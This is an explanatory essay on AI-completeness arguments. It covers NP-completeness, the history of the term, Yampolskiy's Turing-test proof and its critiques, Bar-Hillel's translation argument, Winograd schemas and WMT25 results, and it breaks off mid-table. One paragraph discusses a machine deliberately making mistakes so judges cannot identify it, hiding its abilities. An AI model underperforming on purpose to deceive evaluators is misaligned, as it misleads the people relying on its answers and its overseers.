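# AI-completeness arguments: what follows from the claim that a task requires general intelligence

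## What does it mean to call a task AI-complete?

AI-complete is an informal term in artificial intelligence (AI) research. People who call a task AI-complete claim that every other task people can do reduces to it, so a machine that could do it could do them all. Researchers began using the term in the 1980s, mostly for understanding language and for vision, and later writers applied it to translation, commonsense planning, driving and many other tasks. Related arguments, some of which don't use the term, concern compressing text and predicting its next word. A completeness argument is any argument that doing one task well enough would require general intelligence or would supply it.

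An AI-completeness argument can be true or false only if "general intelligence" has a boundary. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) defines it in the usual sense, as the capacity for the full range of human problem solving, though not necessarily by human methods. The restriction to human problem solving matters because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out, some well-defined problems have no algorithm, so no machine could solve every problem. The same paper objects that once a definition restricts the class of problems, the restriction supplies all of the definition's content. This objection applies to completeness arguments, since they restrict the class to things people can do, and the limits of that class are vague.

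### NP-completeness

The word "complete" comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by how much work a computer needs to solve them. A problem here means a general question with infinitely many instances. For example, a newspaper Sudoku is one instance of the problem of solving Sudoku on grids of any size. If the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, theorists count the problem as efficiently solvable and put it in the class P. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that efficiently, whether or not it can find them efficiently. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku, where filling the grid can be painstaking but checking a filled grid takes seconds.

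A reduction is a cheap procedure that turns any instance of one problem into instances of another, so that solving the second solves the first. Take map colouring, which asks whether three colours are enough to paint a given map with no two neighbours alike. Then take satisfiability, which asks whether a given list of conditions on true-or-false statements can all hold at once. To turn a map into such a list, write three statements for each country ("Peru is red", "Peru is green", "Peru is blue"). Add one condition per country, that at least one of its three statements is true, and three per border, that the two neighbours are not both red, not both green and not both blue. A map with 10 countries and 20 borders becomes 30 statements and 70 conditions, which a computer can write out almost instantly. Any way of meeting the conditions gives a colouring. Whoever has a satisfiability solver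 therefore has a map-colouring solver as well, without ever having thought about maps. (It is easy to get the direction backwards. This reduction shows that satisfiability is at least as hard as colouring.)

A problem is hard for a class when every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class when it also belongs to the class. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is NP-hard but not NP-complete. It is NP-hard because satisfiability reduces to it. Given a satisfiability instance, one can write a program that tries every combination of true and false, stops if one works and otherwise loops forever, and then ask whether that program stops. But the halting problem lies far outside NP, since Turing proved that no algorithm decides it, as *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the question, recounts.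 Turing's definition of reducibility relied on an oracle, an imagined black box that answers every instance of a problem correctly.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and a year later Richard Karp connected 21 well-known problems by a tree of further reductions. Karp explains in *P Versus NP* that if any problem in the tree were easy, satisfiability would be easy, and by Cook's result so would everything in NP. For example, suppose a reduction turns an instance of size *n* into one of size *n*², and a solver takes *m*³ steps on an instance of size *m*. Together they take about *n*⁶ steps, plus the time for the reduction itself. This is slower, but still a fixed power of *n*.

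Proving that a problem is NP-complete links it to other problems but doesn't prove that any of them is hard. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-complete problem has an efficient solution, but nobody has published a proof that they differ. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes described the question as open on December 3, 2026, ten days after Anthropic and OpenAI had proved that VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, differ. Computer scientists are confident that NP-complete problems are hard because decades of work have failed to produce a fast algorithm for any of them, and the reductions between the problems make each failure evidence about all of them.

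### How AI researchers borrowed the word

Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, credits Fanya Montalvo with coining the term "AI-complete". Mallery, a political scientist who also worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, explains in a footnote that the term marks a problem as equivalent in difficulty to "the central AI problem", which is making computers as intelligent as people. The paper is about what computers could do for people who make foreign policy. The expert systems of the day ran on 300 to 15,000 hand-written rules and failed abruptly on any case their programmers had not anticipated. A machine that could read political texts would be much more useful, but Mallery says that because understanding text is AI-complete, "its full solution may be quite distant". Mallery then describes RELATUS, a program he helped to build, which had analysed over a hundred pages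 of English but required the English to be literal and explicit. Mallery thus used the term as a reason to work on a restricted version of the task.

The term was already in use by March 1987, when Erik Mueller completed a doctoral thesis on daydreaming and computation at the University of California, Los Angeles. Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and explained that solving any one AI problem would solve all the others. Mueller presumably meant problems in their full human form, since the explanation taken literally would make noughts and crosses AI-complete.

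The term entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, in 1991. According to the entry, which Yampolskiy (2012) quotes in full in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, solving an AI-complete problem presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence". Its examples are a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. The entry adds that these may look like separate modules, but every attempt "so far (1991)" had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need. The editors later changed only the year, to 1993 in one copy of the Jargon File's *AI-complete* entry, 1996 in the text that Cool Jargon of the Day carried, and 2003 in the latest Jargon File version.

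Stuart Shapiro gave AI-complete tasks a section of their own in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* in 1992. Yampolskiy quotes four entries from it, each with Shapiro's reason:

- Natural language understanding requires encyclopedic knowledge, and therefore a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system.
- Problem solving covers all of AI, since any area that AI researchers investigate consists of problems to solve.
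- Knowledge representation and reasoning, which means storing facts explicitly and deriving further facts from them, is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.
- Vision, or image understanding, may need general intelligence "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough", and correct interpretation implies it.

The reasons vary in quality. The one for problem solving is close to a definition, because if the name covers everything AI researchers do, then solving it solves everything. The one for vision depends on the words "broadly enough", and a program that labels the animals in photographs would not count as interpreting in that sense. The one for knowledge representation merely asserts its conclusion. The case for language is the most substantial, but it infers intelligence from knowledge, and a printed encyclopedia has encyclopedic knowledge too. None of the four includes a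 procedure for turning instances of one task into instances of another, as Karp provided for the 21 problems. For example, nobody in this early literature shows how to rewrite a legal question as a picture to interpret. Yampolskiy and others later proposed formal definitions and reductions.

### Necessity, sufficiency and "too hard for now"

These early users of the term made different claims. The Jargon File's "presupposes" expresses a necessity claim: any system that does the task to the stated standard must have general intelligence. Mueller's explanation is a sufficiency claim: a system that does the task could do every other cognitive task with little added work. Shapiro makes both claims about knowledge representation and reasoning. Either claim needs a standard of performance, such as human-level or perfect. The Jargon File's standard is "as well as a human."

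The necessity claim can be true of a task even if the sufficiency claim is false, as chess illustrates. Programs with no general intelligence now beat every human player, but suppose that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world champion. The necessity claim would then be true of champion-level chess. The sufficiency claim would still be false, because a chess machine takes in a position and outputs a move, and there is no practical way to put a medical question to it. Yampolskiy makes this point about the board, which can encode only limited information. Its 64 squares, each empty or holding one of twelve kinds of piece, carry at most about 237 bits, enough for some thirty typed characters.

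The sufficiency claim can also be true of a task that doesn't require general intelligence. In principle, a table could list a sensible reply to every possible hour of typed conversation, though it would be far too large to build. Its owner could ask it almost any question, so it would be about as useful as the sufficiency claim requires. But the program that runs it would only look up strings, and most people would hesitate to call that general intelligence. The two claims therefore need separate arguments.

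The related term "AI-hard" follows complexity theory's distinction between hard and complete problems. An AI-hard task is at least as hard as an AI-complete one, whether or not people can do it. Yampolskiy's example is programming from a description in ordinary English. A perfect programmer could write, on request, a program that converses like a person, but some programming assignments are beyond human programmers.

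"AI-complete" is also used more loosely, and probably most commonly, to mean "too hard for now". The Jargon File itself glosses an AI-complete problem as "just too hard", and the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long interest in AI, says that people usually use the term to convey how difficult a problem is. Yampolskiy collected published conjectures of AI-completeness, which by 2012 covered dreaming, working out which sense of an ambiguous word a writer means, and "change management for biomedical ontologies". In this looser sense, the term describes the state of the art on some date. A later success makes that description out of date, but is no evidence either way about whether the successful machine is generally intelligent. Under the necessity claim, by contrast, if a machine does the task to the required standard, anyone who held the claim must either accept that the machine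 has general intelligence or give up the claim.

### The Turing test, language models and log loss

Much of the argument since then has concerned conversation and prediction. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell. Since a judge may ask about anything, the test is a natural candidate for a task that contains all the others. Its difficulty also depends on the standard for passing. Mallery describes passing as convincing "an unwitting person", and someone who does not know a test is under way is easier to fool than a suspicious judge who has an hour to ask questions.

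A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training usually starts with next-token prediction, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. The model generates text by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. The assistants the public uses have also had post-training, which shapes how they behave.

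Log loss measures how good the predictions are. It is the penalty

loss = −log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what came next, and the unit is the bit. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/8 costs 3 bits, and 1/1,000 costs about 10. An ideal predictor, one that gives every continuation its true probability, has the lowest average loss possible, but that loss is usually above zero, because much of what comes next is uncertain even to a perfect guesser. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a predictor that knows this pays about 0.47 bits a toss on average, and one that says fifty-fifty pays 1 bit. Real models are imperfect predictors, with limited data and computation, and their loss lies above the ideal. The connection to completeness arguments is that text contains questions followed by answers. After "17 × 24 =" in a reliable textbook, the way to a low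 loss is to give a high probability to 408.

### What people conclude from completeness arguments

People draw four conclusions from AI-completeness arguments. The most modest is that the task is hard. The analogy with NP-completeness supports this less than it seems to, because reductions show only that the problems are either all easy or all hard. Evidence that they are hard has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of failed attempts that the Jargon File cites.

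People also conclude that any machine that does the task is generally intelligent. This conclusion applies the necessity claim to an actual machine, and it can be wrong if the task doesn't require general intelligence or if the machine didn't do the task to the required standard.

A further conclusion is that an AI-complete task will be solved late, after the easier ones, or together with the other AI-complete tasks. For NP-complete problems, a theorem supports "together", because an efficient algorithm for one would give efficient algorithms for the whole class. But the theorem requires efficient reductions and an exact solver, and we can't assume either for translation or vision.

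The last conclusion is that the solver has goals of some kind. A goal here is an outcome that a system's own computation selects actions to bring about across varied circumstances. Some people expect a system trained to predict to end up with prediction as a goal. Others expect that a system able to predict people will take on some of their goals. Both ideas go beyond the definitions of the 1980s and 1990s, which concern what a system can do. Both also need an argument for why training a system to improve some quantity, the training objective, would give the system a goal that it pursues itself.

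## Can AI-completeness be proved?

Early writers gave reasons for calling tasks AI-complete, but no proofs. Between 2003 and 2012, four papers tried to define AI-completeness mathematically, and the last of them includes a proof that the Turing test is AI-complete. The proof is only a few sentences long and follows mostly from how the paper defines the class of tasks. One step fails for the Turing test as Turing described it.

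### Four definitions

Unlike the definition of NP, a definition of AI-completeness has to refer to people, because it concerns the tasks that people can do. Each of the four papers refers to them in a different way.

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) describes tests that most people pass and current programs fail, such as reading a distorted word before opening an email account. The paper defines an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability for each instance and a function that gives the right answers. Some fraction of people must answer correctly with a probability above a threshold δ. A program solves the problem if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and always finishes within a fixed time τ. The problem is hard if no current program solves it and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution".

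Von Ahn and colleagues define hardness by expert agreement because they can't prove that no program could pass their tests. People pass them, and on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself a program. Cryptographers similarly rely on a shared belief that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. A problem is no longer hard in this sense once somebody solves it, and von Ahn and colleagues concede that many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. Hardness also differs from completeness, since the definition doesn't require medicine or law to reduce to reading distorted words. The paper gives a narrower reduction, in which a program that does well on the test can be used to solve the underlying image-recognition problem.

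Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, added a person to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A task's complexity then consists of the human's work and the machine's work, each as a function of the instance size *n*. Šekrst (2020), in *AI-Completeness*, reports some of their examples. Turning scanned pages into text probably needs a fixed amount of human work, however long the text, plus a polynomial amount of machine work. A Turing test of *n* sentences needs human and machine work proportional to *n* if the person remembers the conversation. If the machine has to resend the whole conversation with each new sentence, its work grows as *n*². For 100 sentences, it sends 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 sentences in total. If the person also needs time to read everything the machine sends, the human's work grows as *n*² too.

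By Yampolskiy's account, *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems* (Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz, 2010) divides problems into three classes for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). A problem is AGI-bound if solving it requires human-level intelligence, and AGI-hard if it is at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem. All other problems are of no interest to AGI research. Because the definition of AGI-bound includes the necessity claim, anyone who wants to classify translation as AGI-bound must first show that it requires human-level intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

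Yampolskiy defines AI-complete problems using a human oracle, a function that turns one string of characters into another. In one version, HumanBest, the oracle can do whatever any human mind can do. In another, HumanAverage, it returns the average decision of a very large number of people. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people to do small tasks that programs can't, is a rough working model. An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it. Yampolskiy lets a computer help the human only with formats, for instance by playing a binary file as a video. With more help, the oracle would also solve problems that only computers can solve.

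### The proof for the Turing test

To prove that the Turing test is AI-complete, Yampolskiy has to show that people can do it and that every AI problem converts into it. People can do it because the test asks for human-like performance, which the human oracle has by definition. To convert any instance of any AI problem, the judge puts it to the test-taker as a question and takes the reply as the answer. For example, to find out whether a contract is valid, the judge pastes in the contract and asks.

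This conversion only restates a question as a test question. Proving Cook's theorem about satisfiability took more work, because Cook had to show that a list of conditions on true-or-false statements can describe every step a computer takes in checking an answer. The Turing test proof needs no comparable step, because the class contains everything one can usefully ask a person in writing, and the task is to answer whatever a judge asks in writing.

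A theory of AI-completeness can reasonably start with an easy first step, as complexity theory does. The problem "given a checking program, is there a short input that it accepts?" is NP-complete almost by definition. NP-completeness became important because people then found reductions to problems that look nothing like it, such as colouring maps. So the value of a theory of AI-completeness depends mostly on the reductions that follow the first step.

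The conversion also has a gap, because a reply that a person might give is enough for the Turing test but may not solve the original problem. If a judge asks for the diagnosis of a rare disease, "no idea, I'm not a doctor" is a plausible human reply. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) point out that Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy wouldn't give it away. They argue that such a machine would need to know which questions people can answer in the time available and what errors they tend to make, and that specifying these limits is itself AI-hard. A machine that hides its abilities to pass the test is an unreliable oracle for the original problem.

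There are two ways to repair the proof. One is to use HumanAverage, which shrinks the class to what typical people can do and leaves out most of medicine and law. The other is to change the test to require the best answer any person could give. The conversion then works, but the task becomes answering every question as well as the best human, which is nearly the definition of general intelligence.

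### Question answering, speech and programming

Yampolskiy moves from the Turing test to question answering. A program with an oracle for question answering can turn each of the judge's remarks into a question, pass it to the oracle and send back the answer. The questions must be able to include information from earlier in the conversation, because nobody can answer "and what about her sister?" on its own. Yampolskiy says that without this information, question answering could be done by a machine such as Watson, the IBM program that competed with human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. That seems hasty, since a stand-alone question can be very hard. But the argument does show that "question answering" can name an AI-complete task or a fairly limited one, depending on what a question may contain.

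The reduction to speech understanding uses text-to-speech software to read the written question aloud, and the speech oracle answers it. This works only if understanding speech includes answering questions. An oracle that only transcribed speech, even perfectly, would return the original written question. The reduction therefore shows that answering spoken questions is at least as hard as answering written ones, which few people would doubt. It doesn't show how hard it is to recognize the words.

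Yampolskiy defines programming so that the code must also meet requirements the assignment leaves unstated. For example, a student writing a noughts-and-crosses program is expected to know that it should reply in less than a minute. The reduction turns each remark in a Turing test into an assignment to write a program that responds to it as an average human would. Each program has to respond to only one remark, so it could be a single line that prints a fixed reply, and the difficulty is in choosing that reply. The argument shows that programming is AI-hard if an assignment may contain any question, but it doesn't show how hard it is to write an ordinary program such as a payroll system.

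Programming would not be AI-complete if it included assignments that people cannot do. Yampolskiy's example of an assignment that may be beyond people is "Write a program to pass Turing Test", but the example no longer holds once people have written such a program.

All the tasks in these reductions accept an arbitrary question as input, whether written, spoken or included in a programming assignment. Yampolskiy gives no reductions for machine translation, vision or the other conjectured cases. Those would be more informative, because there is no obvious way to pose a legal question through a photograph or a sentence to translate.

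### Reductions that do all the work

Yampolskiy argues that chess is not AI-complete because the board can hold too little information. That reason is sensible, but the formal definition doesn't support it, and complexity theorists ran into the same problem long ago.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses a waterfall to show how a reduction can do all the computation itself. The philosopher John Searle argued that under some description a waterfall carries out any computation one likes, including a program for playing chess. Aaronson points out that using the waterfall to choose a move would require a reduction, a program that encodes the chess position as a starting state of the water and reads a good move off the final state. Almost certainly, this program would have to work out the move itself, and it would play just as well without the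 waterfall.

The same thing happens if we define the hardest problems in P by copying the definition of NP-completeness. Call a problem P-complete if it is in P and a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for it can solve every other problem in P. Then every problem in P is P-complete, even checking whether a number is odd, because the algorithm can ignore the oracle and solve the other problem by itself. Theorists therefore require weaker reductions. A popular choice limits the algorithm's working memory to about log *n* bits for an input of *n* bits, or a small multiple of 20 bits for a million-bit input. Aaronson's general rule is that the reductions must come from a weaker class than the problems they connect.

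Polynomial time is no weaker than the class of things people can do, assuming they answer within a human lifetime. They can then read questions only up to some maximum length, so the complete list of questions and best human answers is finite, and a program that contained the list could look up any answer quickly. Like the table of replies to every typed conversation, the list would be impossibly large, but Yampolskiy's definition, like the definition of P, doesn't limit the size of the program. A polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every AI problem without an oracle, and chess becomes AI-complete after all. To convert a yes-or-no question into chess, the algorithm looks up the answer, then sets up a position in which one move wins if the answer is yes and a different move wins if it is no.

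Giving people more time doesn't help. Von Ahn and colleagues require only that some people can solve the problem, "even if we have to assume they will live hundreds of years". With unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, so the class would contain everything computers can compute.

Aaronson's rule avoids this problem by allowing only reductions too simple to do the task themselves. Although the definition is too loose without the rule, most of Yampolskiy's own reductions satisfy it, since pasting a remark into a template or reading it aloud doesn't answer it. The rule also makes the sufficiency claim more exact. If a system could do every other cognitive task "with little added work", a program with no general intelligence must be able to do that added work.

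A task can also look easier than it is when part of the work goes into preparing the input. Aaronson notes that factoring would be trivial if every number were given as a list of its prime factors. Similarly, a vision task becomes much easier if someone first describes the picture in words.

### Tasks of bounded size

Polynomial time describes how work grows as instances get larger without limit, but many AI tasks have a largest instance. A five-minute conversation, for example, can contain only a limited number of words. Von Ahn and colleagues say that AI problems as they define them "do not deal with asymptotics", and they set a fixed time limit instead. If computers learn to factor 1,024-bit numbers, a cryptographer can move to 2,048 bits, but reading a distorted word has no comparable parameter to increase.

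For instances of limited size, an exponential algorithm may even be faster than a polynomial one. Aaronson compares an algorithm that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps with one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ. The second, though exponential, is faster for every *n* from 2 to about 30 trillion. Aaronson defends the usual distinction on the grounds that polynomial algorithms have so often turned out to be fast in practice and exponential ones slow. That experience comes from problems such as multiplication and factoring, whose instances can be arbitrarily large, and it is less clear what it implies about conversation.

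Completeness results also concern exact solutions to the hardest instances. Šekrst gives the example of training neural networks. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only three nodes can be set to fit a given list of examples. Developers still train far larger networks, because imperfect settings can work well enough.

### What if the oracle makes mistakes?

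The oracle in the Turing test proof never fails, so the proof doesn't apply to a solver that is right 95% of the time. If a task needs *k* answers that must all be right, and the solver gets each one right independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*ᵏ.

| Calls needed | 95% right per call | 99% right per call | 99.9% right per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
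| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

To complete a 100-call task 95% of the time, the solver could be wrong only about once in 2,000 calls.

Von Ahn and colleagues use the same arithmetic to make tests stricter. If the best program passes a test 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its success rate to 1%. A person who passes 95% of the time would still pass both about 90% of the time.

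Repetition can help the solver too. If each answer is yes or no, the user can ask every question seven times and take the majority answer. A solver that is 95% accurate is then wrong on about one question in 5,000, and it completes the 100-step task 98% of the time, using 700 calls. But this requires the errors to be independent, and a solver that has stored the wrong date for a treaty may give the same wrong date every time. Where solutions are easy to check, as in Sudoku, checking is more reliable, because the user can reject a bad solution and ask for another. Shahaf and Amir's framework can represent some of this, because one of its human oracles is right only with a given probability. Yampolskiy describes that oracle but doesn't use it in the proof.

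The 95% figure also depends on which questions people ask, and a reduction may produce unusual ones. A system could answer 95% of everyday questions correctly but do much worse on the long, contrived questions that result from rewriting an engineering problem as a conversation. *The Relativity of AGI* proves a general version of this worry, that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can mean a system no longer counts as general. So an accuracy score on one task doesn't carry over through a reduction, even a flawless one.

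People also make mistakes, but they still finish long tasks. Šekrst asks why anyone should require AI to do better than people while treating human ability as the peak of intelligence. That is a fair objection to requiring a perfect oracle. But to meet a human-level standard, a solver must notice and repair its errors as people do, as well as match their error rate, and a score on single questions measures only the error rate.

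### Classifying tasks and measuring effort

Researchers often built these frameworks for practical purposes, whereas most of these criticisms rest on the assumption that the frameworks were meant to prove something about intelligence. Von Ahn and colleagues warn that their definition of an AI problem "should not be inspected with a philosophical eye". They wanted researchers to state problems precisely because they had noticed that most AI problems that were precisely stated and publicised, such as chess, had eventually been solved. Shahaf and Amir wanted a way to measure progress across AI as a whole, instead of separately for each problem. According to a University of Illinois description of Amir's research, AI researchers had been breaking problems into parts and solving the parts in isolation, whereas Amir wanted a theory that relates the fundamental problems to each other.

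Classifying tasks by the split between human and machine work is attractive because nobody has to decide whether the machine is intelligent, but the notation is too coarse to show much of the progress between full human work and near-complete automation. Suppose a company transcribes recordings. At first people type out every one, and the human work grows in proportion to the number of recordings, *n*. Later, people might only set up the software, and the human work stays fixed however many recordings come in. If people instead still type one recording in a thousand, the company saves nearly all the labour, but the human work still grows in proportion to *n*. Counting hours would measure such progress better.

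Šekrst rejects the warning about the philosophical eye and thinks that AI problems need that inspection. On this view, even an efficient solution to an AI-complete problem might be only "weak AI", which simulates understanding, and leave open whether the machine really understands. Šekrst draws on Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a computer produces convincing Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. If general intelligence requires understanding, a machine might solve an AI-complete problem without having it. The objection is weaker if general intelligence means the capacity for the full range of human problem solving, because an exact solver for a truly AI-complete task would have that capacity by way of the reductions, whether or not it understood anything.

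Šekrst's other main example is the CAPTCHA, which deep-learning programs eventually solved without any general ability. Šekrst calls it an AI-hard problem, but it was hard only in von Ahn's sense, meaning that researchers agreed nobody knew how to solve it. Because no one had reduced other human tasks to it, solving it gave no reason to expect a generally intelligent machine.

Šekrst also argues that strong AI may not require exact solutions to AI-complete problems. People can find routes through a set of cities that are close to the shortest known, although finding the shortest is a hard problem, and good approximations might be enough for machines too. This is plausible for the task itself, but relying on approximations weakens the case that a machine that can do the task could do everything else, because reductions don't generally preserve approximate answers. The map with 10 countries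 and 20 borders became 70 conditions. A solution that meets 69 of them is a good approximate answer to the satisfiability problem, but on the map it either leaves a country unpainted or gives two neighbours the same colour.

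## Does good translation require general knowledge of the world?

Yampolskiy gave no reduction for translation, but an argument about it predates the term "AI-complete". In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, argued that machines could not translate as well as people because they lack people's general knowledge of the world. By his own account, he was probably the only person anywhere working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. Human judges now rate machine translations as highly as professional ones in many language pairs, so his argument contains an error, although most of its premises were right.

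### The box in the pen

*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) surveyed machine translation research, which employed about 150 people in the United States. Many of them were aiming at fully automatic, high-quality translation. Bar-Hillel counted a translation as high quality if it matched the work of an average qualified translator, occasional mistakes included. An appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that full automation could not reach this standard.

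In the appendix's example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a playpen. A translator into a language with separate words for the two has to choose, and every reader of English chooses the playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. The argument has five steps:

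1. Some words are ambiguous in isolation, but any competent reader knows what they mean in context.
2. What settles the meaning is knowledge about the world. Readers know that a toy box fits in a playpen and doesn't fit in a writing pen.
3. Computers don't have this knowledge, and nobody can supply it.
4. Sentences of this kind occur at least sometimes in the texts that people want translated.
5. A system that gets them wrong needs a human editor to match a qualified translator.

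Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose memorandum of July 1949 started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver proposed to resolve an ambiguous word by looking at *N* words on either side of it. He reasoned that a large enough *N* must make the meaning clear, because nobody who has read a whole well-written book is in doubt about the word in the middle. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, who know things that the book doesn't mention. A longer story about John, for example, might never mention the size of a toy box. Nearby words can also mislead. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but misread "The inkstand was in the pen".

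Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia" and called the idea "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine and fewer than ten. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them, so a machine would need to make the right inferences as well as hold many facts. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might be capable of this, but he knew of no serious proposal for it. That was a reasonable description of the field in 1960, but the lack of a proposal doesn't justify his claim that no "imaginable" program could do it.

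Bar-Hillel admitted to having "no idea" how often such sentences occur, and was ready to accept that a whole article might contain none. He argued in the appendix that as long as they occur sometimes, a machine needs an editor to match a qualified translator. This doesn't follow from the standard set in the survey. Qualified translators make mistakes too, and Bar-Hillel said the comparison is between averages. A machine that fails on one rare sentence could make up for it by avoiding errors that people make elsewhere, so the argument depends on how often these sentences occur, which he didn't know.

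In the appendix, Bar-Hillel also warns against extrapolating from early success. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. The program has eliminated over 99% of the combinations, but about 40% of the choices are still open, because selecting one of 30,000 combinations takes about 15 yes-or-no choices and selecting one of 81 takes a little over 6. The remaining choices are also likely to be the hard ones. Bar-Hillel called such extrapolation a case of the "80% fallacy", because the last 20% takes many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

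### Winograd schemas

A language model's correct translation of "The box was in the pen" would now prove little, because the example is famous and was probably in the model's training data along with the answer. A better test would use many new sentences of the same kind.

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposes such a test as an alternative to the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to a different thing in each. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who used a pair like this in 1972.

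A schema must be so easy that people hardly notice the ambiguity, but it must not be solvable by grammar or simple word associations. For example, "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is unsuitable, since pills can't be pregnant. Pairing sentences that share nearly all their words also helps, because a program that relies on which words usually occur together will tend to give the same answer to both, and so get half of them right.

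Translators face the same problem. "Trophy" is masculine in French and "suitcase" is feminine, so a translator has to know what "it" refers to before choosing *il* or *elle*. One can even hide an unrelated question in a pronoun:

> The dealer bought one item, the table if 391 is a prime number and otherwise the desk. It cost €40.

The French for "table" is feminine and the usual word for "desk" is masculine, so the right pronoun depends on whether 391 is prime. (It isn't, since 17 × 23 = 391.) Any other yes-or-no question, including a legal one, could replace this one, so question answering reduces to translation. The reduction is fragile because a translator can write "the item" instead of a pronoun and leave the question unanswered. It also requires a translator who can answer any question, which is a much higher standard than Bar-Hillel's. It therefore shows that perfect translation of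 contrived texts could be arbitrarily hard, but it provides little evidence about ordinary documents.

Early programs did badly on the challenge. At a contest in 2016, the best entrant answered 58% of the questions correctly but needed 90% to advance. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used language models instead. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn ("because the trophy is too big", "because the suitcase is too big") and chose the version to which the models assigned a higher probability. This gave about 64% on a standard set of 273 questions. A year later Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, reached 90% by further training a language model called RoBERTa on about 44,000 similar problems that crowd workers had written.

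*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) accepted that language models had beaten the test. Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped design the test. The paper concluded that commonsense reasoning was still unsolved and that the schemas were a poor proxy for it, which meant giving up the claim that only a system with common sense could pass. It judged models from around 2020, so its view of what they lacked doesn't automatically apply to the models of 2026.

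Bar-Hillel's argument has a problem whichever interpretation is right. Programs were choosing correctly in cases that depend on facts such as relative size, although nobody had entered any sizes. The models got whatever they were using from large amounts of text, whether or not they represent trophies and suitcases internally. Bar-Hillel had considered only knowledge that people would supply deliberately. Weaver's proposal also looks better than it did in 1960, because the words around "pen" may well be enough to identify its meaning if the program has already processed billions of other sentences.

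### Machines against professional translators

Researchers compare machine translation systems every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems, with human evaluation for 16 language pairs.

The organisers deliberately made the 2025 test difficult. They used a program that predicts how hard a text is to translate, and kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and transcripts of speech. They then gave the annotators the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. Translation agencies supplied human translations for 15 of the language pairs, and the annotators scored these too. For most pairs, the annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The annotators included professional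 translators for some pairs, paid crowd workers for six, and linguists, researchers and students for the three pairs that Charles University handled, although Kocmi and colleagues call the annotators professional.

The human translations reached the top cluster, meaning the group that no other entry significantly beat, in only 6 of 15 pairs. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, which finished ahead of the human translation or level with it in 10 of the 15. The scores for some of the pairs show how much the gap varied:

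| Language pair | Human translation | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|
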